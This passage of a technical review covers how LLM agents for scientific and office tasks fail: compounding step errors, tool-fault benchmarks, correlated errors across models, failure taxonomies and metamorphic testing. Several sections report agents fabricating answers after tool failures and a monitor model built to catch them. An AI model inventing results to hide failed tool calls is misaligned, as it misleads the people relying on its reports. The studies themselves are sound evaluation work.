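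Ríos-García and colleagues then started new runs from part of an earlier successful one, including its tool calls and reasoning. In procedural domains, one or two good steps were enough to raise the success rate. In the two domains above and in planning chemical syntheses, the agents improved only when they received all but the last one or two steps of the solution.

In a statistical model of these results, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the harness for 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that work on the harness can't fix the problem, but they compared only two harnesses, both simple loops that differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls. Their finding doesn't rule out gains from a harness that checks results or blocks unsupported answers.

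### How errors compound

A small error rate per step becomes a large one over a long task. If each of *n* steps goes wrong with probability *e*, and the agent catches and repairs a share *r* of the errors, the whole task succeeds with probability

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time and repairs no errors completes a 50-step task 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. If it repairs half of its errors, it completes the task 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78% of the time.

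The formula assumes that steps fail independently and at the same rate, that any unrepaired error makes the task fail, and that repairs cause no new errors. Unusual inputs break the independence assumption, because one strange molecule can cause trouble at every step. Suppose the agent succeeds at 99.9% of steps on ordinary inputs, which make up nine in ten, and at 90.9% of steps on unusual ones. The average success rate is still 99% per step, but now about 86% of 50-step tasks succeed. About 69% of the failures come from unusual inputs, on which the agent completes less than 1% of tasks.

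Benchmarks confirm that longer tasks are harder, but they don't confirm the simple formula. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 1,780 tools and 259 tasks from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. GPT-5 solved 58.8% of tasks with up to three steps and 34.6% of those with eight or more. If every step had the same independent chance of success, 58.8% on the short tasks would imply at most 24% on the long ones. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 57.4% to 20.3%, close to what the formula predicts. Long tasks also differ from short ones in content, so step count isn't the only cause of the drop.

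Yang and colleagues tested the effect more directly by giving six models tasks with two linked tools. The models had to look up a fact, or get it from another model, and then use it in a calculation. They solved over 98% of the tasks when the tools were correct, but only 20–26% when both tools returned false content.

### What the recovery tests inject

To recover from an error, an agent must notice it, diagnose it and choose a suitable response. Several benchmarks test this by disturbing the tools. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects timeouts, rate limits, partial data and changed formats into office tasks. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares unreliable tools with unclear or contradictory users. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolBench-X, whose 1,106 tasks always leave at least one way to reach the right answer. *BENCH2ROBUST*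 (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) controls whether the agent should retry, switch tools or stop. SciAgentGym instead analyses 6,617 errors that arose naturally while agents used its scientific tools.

| Benchmark | What goes wrong | Models | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench | Timeouts, rate limits, partial data, changed formats | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one that reflects on its failures from 35 of 52 |
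| AgentNoiseBench | Five kinds of tool noise, five of user noise | 24, up to GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61% with tool noise and to 72% with user noise in customer service |
| ToolBench-X | Outdated documentation, garbled calls, crashes, changed output, conflicting sources | 12, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The best model solved 51%, GPT-5.4 45% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41% |
| Bench2Robust | Six visible and three silent faults, plus blocked tools | 7, including GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 | Success fell in 69 of 70 comparisons, by up to 47 points |
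| SciAgentGym | The agents' own errors | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and others | The median model adapted after 33% of errors and corrected the faulty argument after 7% |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows because the severity of the faults differs so much. In Bench2Robust, a call to an unblocked tool can have a 40% chance of failing, up to five such faults per task. In AgentNoiseBench, a language model generates the noise, using instructions that Wang and colleagues tuned to make a strong agent fail. Both are stress tests and don't estimate how often agents fail in normal use. ReliabilityBench is milder, but it recorded so few faults that its two agents may be equally good. The finding that tool noise does more harm than user noise also depends on the tasks. On VitaBench, another set of interactive tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 53% to 45% with either kind of noise.

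A low score under faults can also mean that the agent couldn't do the task even without them. *UndoBench* (2026) therefore pairs every faulty run with a fault-free run that uses the same random seed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also points out that most benchmarks give a fabricated answer the same score as an honest report of failure. AgentRobustBench, for example, counted only a correct retry as success.

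ToolBench-X gives the clearest evidence that the hardest part of recovery is identifying the problem. On 200 of its tasks, Tian and colleagues gave five models a second chance after a failure. Ten extra rounds of interaction raised accuracy by 3.5–11.5 points. A short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5–35.5 points, which recovered most of the accuracy lost to the faults. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, solved 84% of the tasks with the hint and 52% with the extra rounds. So these models could often repair a problem once they knew what it was. A deployed agent wouldn't get such a hint, because somebody would first have to know that its answer was wrong and why.

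### Passing and lasting faults

A timeout often disappears on the next call, but a missing file does not. When an error message doesn't show which kind of fault has occurred, the agent can learn something by retrying. Suppose that half of all faults are lasting, and that each retry of a passing fault works half the time. After *m* failed retries, the probability that the fault is lasting is

1 / (1 + 2⁻ᵐ).

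This gives 67% after one failed retry, 80% after two and 89% after three. Two or three retries are therefore reasonable. After that, the agent should try another source or report the failure.

In ordinary fault tests, an agent that retries everything can look skilful because the fault happened to clear. Bench2Robust avoids this by setting in advance whether and how each task can be completed. In some tasks the original tool still works despite occasional faults, in others it stays blocked but an alternative exists, and the rest cannot be completed. The final scores leave out the impossible tasks because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly. This omission is unfortunate because stopping is often the right response to a request that has no valid answer.

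Agents don't seem to adjust their first reaction to an error much. In ToolBench-X, models retried the same tool after 44–76% of first errors, and how often a model retried had little to do with its accuracy. In nearly half of the failed runs, the model kept calling tools intensively without recovering.

Retries help only if the agent notices a fault, and a silent fault looks like a successful call. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents received partial or malformed data in 609 runs and repeated the faulty call at most once in 554 of them. More retries might not have helped, because the same call kept returning damaged data. In such cases the agent needs to make a different query, such as asking how many records the database holds in total. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which covers 15,456 altered cases, also found the sharpest losses when the tool's output changed.

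Agents can repair some lasting faults. When agents could change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success on locked files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B reached only 4.2%. But a laboratory may have locked a file for good reason, so an agent needs explicit permission to unlock it.

### Remedies with measured effects

| Remedy | Tested on | Outcome measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
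| Prompt to verify conflicting results with more tool calls | Six models, false code output | False output adopted | 40.2% | 30.4% |
| Prompt to report missing data and never invent values | Four agents, nine faults | Fabricated answers | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Monitor that checks the agent's steps and final answer | The same four agents | Fabricated answers | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Memory of how to recover from each tool's errors | Qwen3-4B, customer service with faults | Tasks solved | 20.1% | 36.9% |
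| Reinforcement learning with injected faults | Qwen3-4B, the same tasks | Tasks solved | 20.1% | 26.4% |
| Error-recovery examples added to the training data | Qwen3-VL-8B, science tasks | Tasks solved | 26.6% | 30.1% |

Prompts are easy to add but help only a little. The verification prompt barely changed accuracy when the tools were correct, but it reduced adoption of false search results only from 75.4% to 70.0%. The honesty prompt worked best on visible errors. On partial data, fabrication stayed at about 40%, because an agent that fails to detect missing data also fails to recognize that it is filling the gap with invented data.

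Warning labels on tool output, such as a flag that a molecule is unlike any in a predictor's training data, may have little effect on agents. Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as having low or high reliability and told six models to take the label into account. The models adopted 70.3% of the results labelled low and 74.9% of those labelled high. When a warning is serious, it is safer for the harness to withhold the result or stop the run.

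The monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* is a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that gives advice after errors and reviews the final answer. In an early version, it judged on its own whether answers were fabricated, and 39 of its 118 rejections were of correct answers. The later version uses code for most of the review, checking whether the main values in the answer appear in any tool output and recalculating sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. The agent can revise a rejected answer once. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, but the monitor was a stronger model than any of the agents it supervised, and the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from its advice and how much from the code checks.

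The recalculation can't detect missing rows. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the correct figure was 48,750, because it had received only half the records. Adding up those same records again gives 32,000. With partial data, a version of the monitor that relied on code alone for the final review didn't reduce fabrication (38.3% without it and 40.7% with it).

A second calculation is a useful check to the extent that it can fail for different reasons than the first. Suppose that two calculations are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases, and even then they will usually disagree. If 60% of the errors come from something they share, such as a truncated file or a default multiplicity, both give the same wrong number about 3% of the time. Changing the data source, the method or the suspect setting therefore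 catches more errors than repeating the run. The agent also needs a plan for when the results disagree. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) similarly treats filtering out rejected evidence as only part of the solution, because the agent still has to find an answer elsewhere or decline to give one.

The recovery memory in Bench2Robust lists alternatives for each tool, rules for when to retry, verify or escalate, and an estimate of how often tasks recovered after each type of error. With no prior knowledge, an estimate of this kind after *s* recoveries in *n* tasks is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is one half for a tool that the agent has never used, so the memory is least useful for rare tools. The version in the table also updated its estimates after every task using the benchmark's evaluation, which a laboratory often won't have.

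Training on failures has given mixed results. In Bench2Robust, reinforcement learning and the memory together reached 40.8%, but the trained model without the memory gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a separate test of function calling. Shen and colleagues call error-recovery examples essential, but the difference in the table is about nine of 259 tasks and could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples that included successful resistance to false search results. The model then adopted false results more often (78.6%, up from 68.8%), and its accuracy with correct results fell from 94.5% to 85.6%.

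The choice of tools in the training data may matter more. When Shen and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on web search, file and calendar tools, its score on the science tasks fell from 23.4% to 18.5%. Training on physics tools alone raised the score to 28.2%, and the model also improved in chemistry, biology and materials science.

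## How failures cluster across tasks and models

A laboratory that finds 200 failed runs in its agent's logs may have 200 separate problems or a single expired password. The count alone doesn't distinguish them, because failures can belong together in four ways:

| What the failures share | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| One task | The agent gets the energy of oxygen wrong on every attempt | Repeat the task |
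| One task, across models | Agents built on three companies' models all get oxygen wrong | Run other models on the task |
| A region of inputs | The agent gets most molecules with unpaired electrons wrong | Test similar inputs |
| A cause | The agent leaves rarely used arguments at their defaults, in chemistry and in sequencing | Build different tasks that contain the suspected cause |

Running an agent several times helps if it fails on different tasks each time, and adding a second model helps if the two models fail on different tasks. Neither helps much if the failures come from a tool that every run uses.

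### Repeated failures on one task

An agent that succeeds on 90% of single attempts has a pass^8 (the probability of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task) of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 if every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent. Its pass^8 is 0.90 if it always fails on one task in ten and always solves the rest.

A laboratory might run an agent with a 90% success rate three times per task and take the majority answer. If all tasks are equally hard for the agent, at least two of the three runs are right about 97% of the time, so the extra runs remove most of the errors. But if the agent always fails on one task in ten and always solves the rest, the success rate stays at 90%.

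Two attempts per task are enough to tell which situation is closer to the truth. If *p* is the agent's chance of solving a particular task, pass^k is the average of *p*ᵏ over all tasks, and therefore

pass^2 = (average of *p*)² + variance of *p*.

In the example, pass^2 is 0.81 if the tasks are equally hard and 0.90 if one in ten always fails and the rest always pass. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of *p*, which measures how unevenly failures are spread across tasks.

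### Different models on the same tasks

In the chemistry tasks of Crucible Bench, failures fell very unevenly. Liu and colleagues counted every answer below full credit as a failure. With 14 models and 1,078 tasks there are 15,092 answers, of which 9,587 (63.5%) failed. The failures fell on 1,005 tasks, which leaves 73 tasks that no model failed. If each answer had failed independently with a probability of 63.5%, the expected number of such tasks would be

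1,078 × 0.365¹⁴ ≈ 0.0008.

This calculation assumes one answer per model and task. Liu and colleagues ran each model three times and don't state how many runs the error count covers, but their other figures fit only a single run. The 14 models made 98 attempts at the seven impossible design tasks, which is one attempt per model and task. If the 9,587 failures came from all three runs, the failure rate would be 21%, which is far too low for models with an average score of 0.44.

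Partial credit explains a small part of the gap. On 170 tasks, an answer can earn most of the credit and still count as a failure. But even if every answer to those tasks failed, the expected number of fully solved tasks among the other 908 would be less than 0.01 with independent failures.

Differences in difficulty explain much more. If a tenth of the tasks were easy enough for each model to solve 97% of them, about 70 of those tasks would be solved by all 14 models, even if the models' errors were otherwise unrelated. The 73 tasks therefore show that the same tasks are easy for all the models, but not that the models make the same mistakes.

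The yield predictions come closer to showing a shared mistake, because all 50 tasks have the same format and tolerance. The models got between 14% and 26% of them right. If their errors were independent at those rates, about two or three of the 50 reactions would be missed by all 14 models, but half were. The models' shared tendency to predict that reactions will work probably explains part of this, since every model missed the same nine or more of the ten reactions with yields below 20%.

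Stronger models can also share a mistake that weaker ones avoid. Some tasks in Crucible Bench ask the agent to find the best conditions for a palladium-catalysed reaction within a limited number of experiments. These conditions include the ligand, a molecule that binds to the palladium and changes how it behaves. Triphenylphosphine, a simple ligand, gave the highest average yield in most of these tasks. The three models with the best overall scores, along with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, started with the more elaborate ligands XPhos or SPhos and rarely tried triphenylphosphine. On average, these four models scored lower on these reactions than the other ten.

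Two models giving the same wrong answer is better evidence of a shared mistake than both models failing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. On a question with three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate, and between models with the same developer or base architecture.

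However, some wrong options are more plausible than others, and two accurate models may both choose the one closest to the truth. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers for two models. If one model is wrong twice and the other three times, both are wrong in six pairings, and the measure counts how many of those six have matching answers. It then compares the result with how often the remaining models' wrong answers match on the same question, so that a question that misleads all the models in the same way doesn't make two particular models look alike.

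Models' errors can be strongly correlated when they express judgements as probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The study cites 0.1–0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If the models are equally accurate, averaging their three forecasts removes only about 15% of the error variance of a single forecast, compared with two thirds if their errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome leads to large errors in every sensible forecast.

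Agents that use tools share errors too. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) compared four agents on 2,737 warnings from programs that scan code for security flaws. The agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 in the same harness and had to decide whether each warning was justified. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of these shared errors came from one repository where the labels, rather than the agents, may be wrong. Without that repository, all four were wrong on 309 warnings, compared with about 65 expected, so the ratio was still close to five.

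Dar also compared the mix of actions in different runs, on a scale where 1 means an identical mix. Two models working on the same warning scored 0.58, while one model working on two different warnings scored 0.29. Pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts had action mixes almost as similar as those of pairs that agreed. The agents therefore differed much more in how they judged the evidence than in how they gathered it.

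Newer models still share many failures, at least in robotics. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents control simulated robots. On 456 hard tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 34%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25% and Gemini 4 Argon solved 24%. If their successes had been independent, 62% of the tests would have been solved by at least one model, but only 48% were. GPT-6 Astra solved 59% of the tests that Claude Opus 5.5 solved and about 25% of those that Claude failed.

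The other two models solved 64 of the 303 tests that GPT-6 Astra failed, or 21%. But each agent had only one attempt per test, so some of this gain is luck. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra again without telling it when it had succeeded, it solved about 16% of 188 tests that it had failed before. One more attempt by the same model solved nearly as large a share as two different models did, although the sets of tests weren't identical.

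When two of these three agents failed the same test, they failed at the same stage in 56% of cases, compared with the 31% expected by chance. Agents can fail at the same stage through different errors. In one test, a robot has to catch a ball in a cup twice. Seven of the eight agents made the first catch and then missed the second, in different ways. Coding agents assigned most of the stage labels, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

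A laboratory that wants one model to check another needs to know how often the checker is wrong when the first model is wrong. A checker from a different developer is a sensible choice, but the evidence suggests that two strong models will still share many errors. The laboratory can measure this overlap on its own unusual inputs, where both models may have learned the same wrong expectation.

### Failures in the same region of inputs

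*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) examines whether an agent that fails on one input also fails on similar ones. Its agents are much simpler than language model agents. They are neural networks that learned by trial and error to control simulated machines. In one simulation, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Four numbers describe each test: the cart's starting position and speed, and the pole's starting angle and speed of rotation.

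Lin and colleagues spread up to 100,000 tests over the possible starting values in three such simulations and plotted where the agents failed. They used eight training algorithms in all. Many failures formed solid blocks, and within one simulation the blocks lay in similar places for agents trained with different algorithms. This suggests the blocks came more from the difficulty of the task than from the training. Other failures were scattered points that didn't fit the expected pattern.

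Failures that occur in blocks are easier to find than scattered ones, because a tester who can guess where a block lies will reach it quickly. In the cart-and-pole task, a search that favoured extreme starting values needed about 63 tests on average to find a first failure, compared with about 490 for random testing. Scattered failures can't be targeted this way, and a long search can miss them.

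The comparison with language model agents is only an analogy. Two starting positions of a cart are close if their numbers are close, but chemists can measure the distance between two molecules in many ways. For example, oxygen and nitrogen are both small molecules made of two identical atoms, but only oxygen has unpaired electrons. To find the cluster of failures that includes oxygen, a tester has to group molecules by the property that causes the failures, and often learns what that property is only from the failures themselves.

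Some failures of language model agents seem to cluster in particular kinds of task. In the office tasks of Suresh Babu and Indukuri, the errors were concentrated in calendar requests that depended on dates. Dar grouped the security verdicts by subject and found that all four agents were right only about a quarter of the time on front-end script injection and network encryption. On code that the agents identified as third-party or not used in production, they were right almost 90% of the time.

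The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because Dar grouped the verdicts by the agents' own explanations. An agent that describes code as third-party has usually decided that the warning is unjustified, and 89% of the warnings were unjustified. A laboratory can avoid this problem by defining its groups from properties of the input, such as a molecule's charge, before the agent runs.

### Causes and symptoms in failure taxonomies

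*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) collects more than 60 named categories of agent failure from 27 papers and sorts them into six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faults in measurement. The lists of failures it compares include ToolScan, which covers tool calls, and MAST, which covers multi-agent systems.

The lists sort failures by different criteria. This table's last column gives the label that seems to fit an agent that left oxygen's multiplicity at the default of 1.

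| Taxonomy | Categories | What it sorts by | Label for the oxygen error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolScan | 7 | What is wrong with the tool call | Incorrect argument value |
| Crucible Bench | 5 | What is wrong with the answer | Inaccurate value |
| MAST | 14 | Specification, coordination or verification | Verification failure |
| *Diagnosing with Insights* | 10 | Where the failure shows in the trajectory | Invocation issue |
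| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | 65 | Responsible part, mechanism, stage and ability | Depends on whether the documentation mentions the default |

Most of these labels describe symptoms rather than causes. "Inaccurate value" covers a wrong multiplicity, a truncated file and an invented number, which each need a different fix. "Incorrect argument value" is more specific, but it doesn't show whether the model lacked the information that oxygen has unpaired electrons, or had it but missed that the tool needed it as input. A label identifies a cause only if it can be used to predict what would change the outcome. If the agent sets oxygen's multiplicity correctly once the schema describes the default, the missing description was at least part of the cause.

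Albayaydh and colleagues are somewhat reassured that independent teams arrived at overlapping categories. This agreement suggests that people can recognise the categories, but different teams could just as easily agree on a list of symptoms.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) separately records which part of the system was responsible for a failure. Suppose an agent keeps repeating a failed tool call. If it ignores a clear error message, the fault is the agent's, and a limit on retries may help. If the call is valid but the database's interface has changed, the fault lies outside the agent, and the laboratory should monitor the interface instead.

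One study classified 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from public software projects on GitHub. The papers emphasised planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub records mostly concerned tools, interfaces and infrastructure. Neither source shows how common each type of failure is in practice, since researchers write about failures that interest them and developers report those they can see. Still, a researcher who reads only papers could underestimate how often tools cause failures.

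Assigning the labels takes judgement, and pairs of human annotators agreed well but far from perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.61–0.79). Translating between taxonomies is harder. Li and colleagues checked whether MAST could express 50 of the GitHub failures, once by matching categories and once by reading each case. The two methods gave the same answer for only 36.

Language models are even less reliable at diagnosing failures, or at least they were a year ago. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026) found that GPT-5.1, the best model tested, correctly diagnosed only about 18% of failures when it simply read the trajectory. Such models often mistake a symptom for the cause. Bi and colleagues built a system that first turns the trajectory into a graph of steps and then checks for each type of failure separately. On trajectories where they had planted the errors, its accuracy was 28–54%,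 depending on the model. Newer models probably do better, but a model's explanation of why an agent failed is still a hypothesis that needs testing.

### Testing a suspected cause

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, automated such tests. Their system uses GPT-5.6-sol to build tasks and analyse failures, and works as follows:

1. **Build a valid test.** The system starts from a benchmark task that the agent has failed once and changes the setting while keeping the question. A reference solution must pass the test, and doing nothing must fail it. A separate reviewer looks for shortcuts, unstated requirements and leaked answers.
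2. **Explain the failure.** If the agent fails the new test, the model names the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it occurred, the condition that triggered it and a correction.
3. **Build sibling tasks.** These keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data, tools or output format. They go through the same validation.
4. **Run the same agent on the siblings.** A model judges whether the same error recurs. With at least three siblings, the system attributes the error to the agent's behaviour if it recurs in two thirds or more of them. It calls the error task-specific if it recurs in none, and the evidence weak if it recurs in fewer than two thirds.
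5. **Group failures by cause.** The system compares the explanations, links those that describe the same mechanism and splits groups whose members aren't similar enough.
6. **Describe each group.** The description must fit every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it.

The suspected trigger for the oxygen error would be a molecule with an even number of electrons, some of them unpaired, combined with a tool that assumes all electrons are paired. Disulfur, methylene and a high-spin iron(II) complex would be suitable related test cases, in tasks that require different quantities. If the agent keeps the default spin multiplicity in at least two of the three, the problem isn't specific to oxygen.

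Validation rejected 987 candidate tests over 1,451 rounds of building. Checks with a reference solution and an idle agent rejected 349, and the reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed those checks. The most common defect was a shortcut that let an agent earn credit without doing the intended work.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to 22 configurations that combined seven harnesses with 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The tasks came from areas such as data pipelines, spreadsheets, customer service and law, but none came from chemistry. They collected 1,244 failures and produced 536 descriptions. One description covers agents that hand a customer over to a human and then omit the required closing steps. Another covers agents that keep planning a tool call until the run ends without making it.

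These descriptions are much narrower than ordinary taxonomy categories. When the researchers sorted 961 of the failures into eight fixed categories, 264 counted as incomplete work. Those 264 were spread across 163 of the system's groups. An agent that never starts and one that doesn't save its result both deliver nothing, but they need different fixes.

Many of the groups are too narrow to establish a recurring failure mode. Of the 565 groups the system formed, 361 contain a single failure and only 27 contain failures from more than one configuration. But if failure A resembles B and B resembles C, looser grouping can put all three together even when A and C have little in common. Without the check on whole groups, 650 of the 961 failures merged into one group.

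The sibling tests give better evidence of recurrence, but they covered few of the failures. Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached this stage:

| Result of the sibling tests | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two thirds of siblings | 20 |
| Error recurred in some siblings, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| Error recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

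Among the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and only 21% met the two-thirds rule. A convincing explanation of one failed run is therefore weak evidence that the agent will repeat the error elsewhere.

The rule is rough. The agent normally gets three attempts at each sibling, and a sibling counts if the error recurs in at least one of them. With three siblings, an error with a 30% chance of occurring on each attempt would therefore meet the rule about 73% of the time. An error with a 10% chance would not appear in any of the nine attempts about 39% of the time, and the system would then label it task-specific even though it could occur on any task.

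To check the descriptions, two people each judged 30 failures, once with the assigned description and once with a similar one from another group. They accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of the alternatives. This good agreement, though on a small sample, shows that the descriptions fit what happened in the runs. But even an accurate description, such as "stops before saving the file", doesn't explain why the agent stops.

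Related configurations were more likely to share failures. Huang and colleagues found that four of the nine pairs differing only in model version or only in harness had at least one group in common, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs. Nine pairs is a small sample, and six of them used Claude Sonnet 5, but the result fits the finding that models from one developer make similar errors. It also suggests that a laboratory should rerun its known failures after upgrading a model instead of assuming the upgrade fixed them.

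### One fault in many runs

Sometimes the shared cause lies outside the model. Dar's system, Taxi, looks for patterns in large collections of trajectories without running a language model on each one. It converts every step into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and groups the vectors with a standard clustering algorithm. A language model then names each cluster based on a small sample of its steps. Engineers can also search the steps for exact text, such as an error message.

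Dar reports several cases from the system's everyday use. One cluster contained searches that all returned nothing. The agents had written valid search patterns, but a later tool treated them as if they matched no text. Many of the agents tried something else and still finished their tasks, so the success rate did not reveal the fault. A second cluster contained nearly identical login failures from many unrelated runs, all caused by one revoked credential. In a third, agents kept trying to use a program that was not installed.

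These are anecdotes without failure counts, and Dar doesn't report how many clusters didn't help find a fault. They do show how clusters of symptoms can help people find a cause. Each cluster only grouped steps that looked alike, and someone then had to inspect the tool or the account to find the fault. Steps that look alike can also have different causes. For example, an empty search result may come from a broken tool, a misspelt gene name or a gene that isn't in the database.

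Shared tools are especially relevant to technical agents. Singh and colleagues audited biology tools and found that most of the confirmed failures were in the databases' interfaces and the wrappers around them. If a wrapper drops the organism field, it does so for every agent and model that uses it. A hundred runs that hit this fault therefore provide little more information about the failure rate than one run does.

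A fault of this kind can also make the sibling tests misleading. If every sibling test uses the same broken search tool, the error recurs each time, and applying the two-thirds rule would wrongly attribute it to the agent's behaviour. At least one sibling test should therefore get the same information another way. A revoked credential is simpler to test because an engineer can renew it and rerun the failed tasks.

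## Building test cases from unusual inputs

A test case for an agent consists of a request, an environment with the files and tools the agent can use, and a verifier that checks whether the result is acceptable. Unusual inputs are rare among a laboratory's ordinary requests, so testers have to search for them or make them. Each method misses some failures, and which ones it misses depends on where its cases come from.

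| Source of cases | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written cases | A specialist's knowledge of past trouble | A few cases with known answers | Trouble that the specialist hasn't met |
| Rare records from archives | A database and a filter, such as "charge is not zero" | Real inputs, often in large numbers | Inputs that nobody recorded |
| Perturbed ordinary cases | A solved case and one controlled change | Pairs of runs to compare | Inputs unlike any ordinary case |
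| Injected tool faults | A solved case and a faulty tool response | Runs in which the tester knows what failed and when | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
| Generated edge cases | Written rules, tools and a database | Requests that test combinations of rules | Rules that nobody wrote down |
| Reconstructed incidents | A report of a past failure | One version with the suspected cause and one without it | Failures that nobody noticed |

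### Experts and archives

A chemist who once calculated oxygen's energy with the wrong spin multiplicity can turn that mistake into a test case in a few minutes. The test consists of a request for the energy, PySCF as the tool, and a tolerance of 1 kcal/mol around the known value for a multiplicity of 3. But experts write tests slowly, and they also make mistakes in them.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. People and language models had reviewed the tasks before release, and testers had tried to exploit them, but the audit still found 28 that needed repair. Some of these had more than one defect. In 57% of the 28, the instructions and the verifier didn't match. For example, one verifier required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention.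 In 43%, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a package version or a public interface. In 29%, the environment caused problems, such as a memory limit that was too tight.

Changes outside the task are a particular risk for technical tests, because a change to a live database can break a test that queries it or alter the test's correct answer. Storing a copy of the database's response avoids this.

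A tester can take real inputs from an archive by writing a filter, such as "contains a metal", and drawing a random sample from the matching records. The sample represents inputs of that kind, at least as the archive records them. Filtering by difficulty, as the ChemEAGLE study did with chemical names, produces harder cases, but the results don't show how models handle names in general.

Archives also have gaps, such as the shortage of failed reactions in the chemical literature. A public record may be in the model's training data, so a right answer may come from memory. Using recent records or a laboratory's own files reduces this problem. Finally, many records lack a trustworthy answer, as some of the ChemEAGLE names did.

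### Changing an ordinary case

In perturbation, the tester takes a case that the agent can solve and changes one thing, knowing how the change should affect the result. For example, adding irrelevant text to the prompt should make no difference, while corrupting a file should lead the agent to report a problem. *BioAgent Bench* used both kinds of change.

Since the original and perturbed cases differ in only one respect, a difference in results that exceeds the normal variation between runs points to that change as the cause. However, a perturbed case still resembles the original, which limits what the method can test. For example, rewriting the notation of a common drug doesn't show how the agent would handle a metal complex.

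### Metamorphic testing

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, as with the energy of a molecule that no one has studied. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between two or more runs instead of checking a single answer.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, surveyed 93 studies of the method. In their definition, *f* is the function that the system should compute, and a metamorphic relation is a condition on several inputs and their outputs,

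R(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)),

that must hold if the system is correct. For a chemistry agent, a test could go as follows:

1. **Choose a source input.** The tester asks for the energy of acetate, written `CC(=O)[O-]`.
2. **Transform it.** The tester makes the same request with the equally valid string `[O-]C(C)=O`.
3. **Run the agent on both.** This gives two energies, *E*₁ and *E*₂.
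4. **Check the relation.** The test passes if |*E*₁ − *E*₂| is below a small tolerance, such as 0.1 kcal/mol.

The tolerance is necessary because a program that builds three-dimensional coordinates may start from a slightly different arrangement of atoms for each string. A long, flexible molecule can even settle into two shapes with clearly different energies, so rigid molecules give a cleaner test.

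If two strings for the same rigid molecule give different energies, at least one energy is wrong, although the test doesn't show which. Energies that match can still both be wrong. For example, oxygen can be written as `O=O` or `[O]=[O]`. With the default multiplicity, both strings give the same energy, about 30 kcal/mol too high, so catching the error requires a different test.

| Change to the request | What must hold | Error it can expose |
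|---|---|---|
| Write the same molecule differently | The energy stays the same | A misread or miscopied structure |
| Ask for other multiplicities too | None gives a lower energy than the reported ground state | The wrong spin state, as with oxygen |
| Split a database query into two halves | The two counts add up to the count for the whole | Truncated results |
| Give a temperature in °C instead of kelvin | The answer stays the same | A unit error |

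The split query exposes a fault that produces no error message. Suppose 10,000 records match, but the interface returns at most 1,000 per query. The full query returns 1,000 records, and two queries that each match half of the records also return 1,000 each. The halves add up to 2,000 rather than 1,000, so the relation fails even though nobody knows the true number of matches.

An agent's answers also vary from run to run. If an agent is right 90% of the time and its wrong answers never match, two runs of the same request disagree in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of cases. A 19% disagreement rate between two notations would therefore not show that notation matters. The tester also has to repeat the unchanged request and compare the two disagreement rates.

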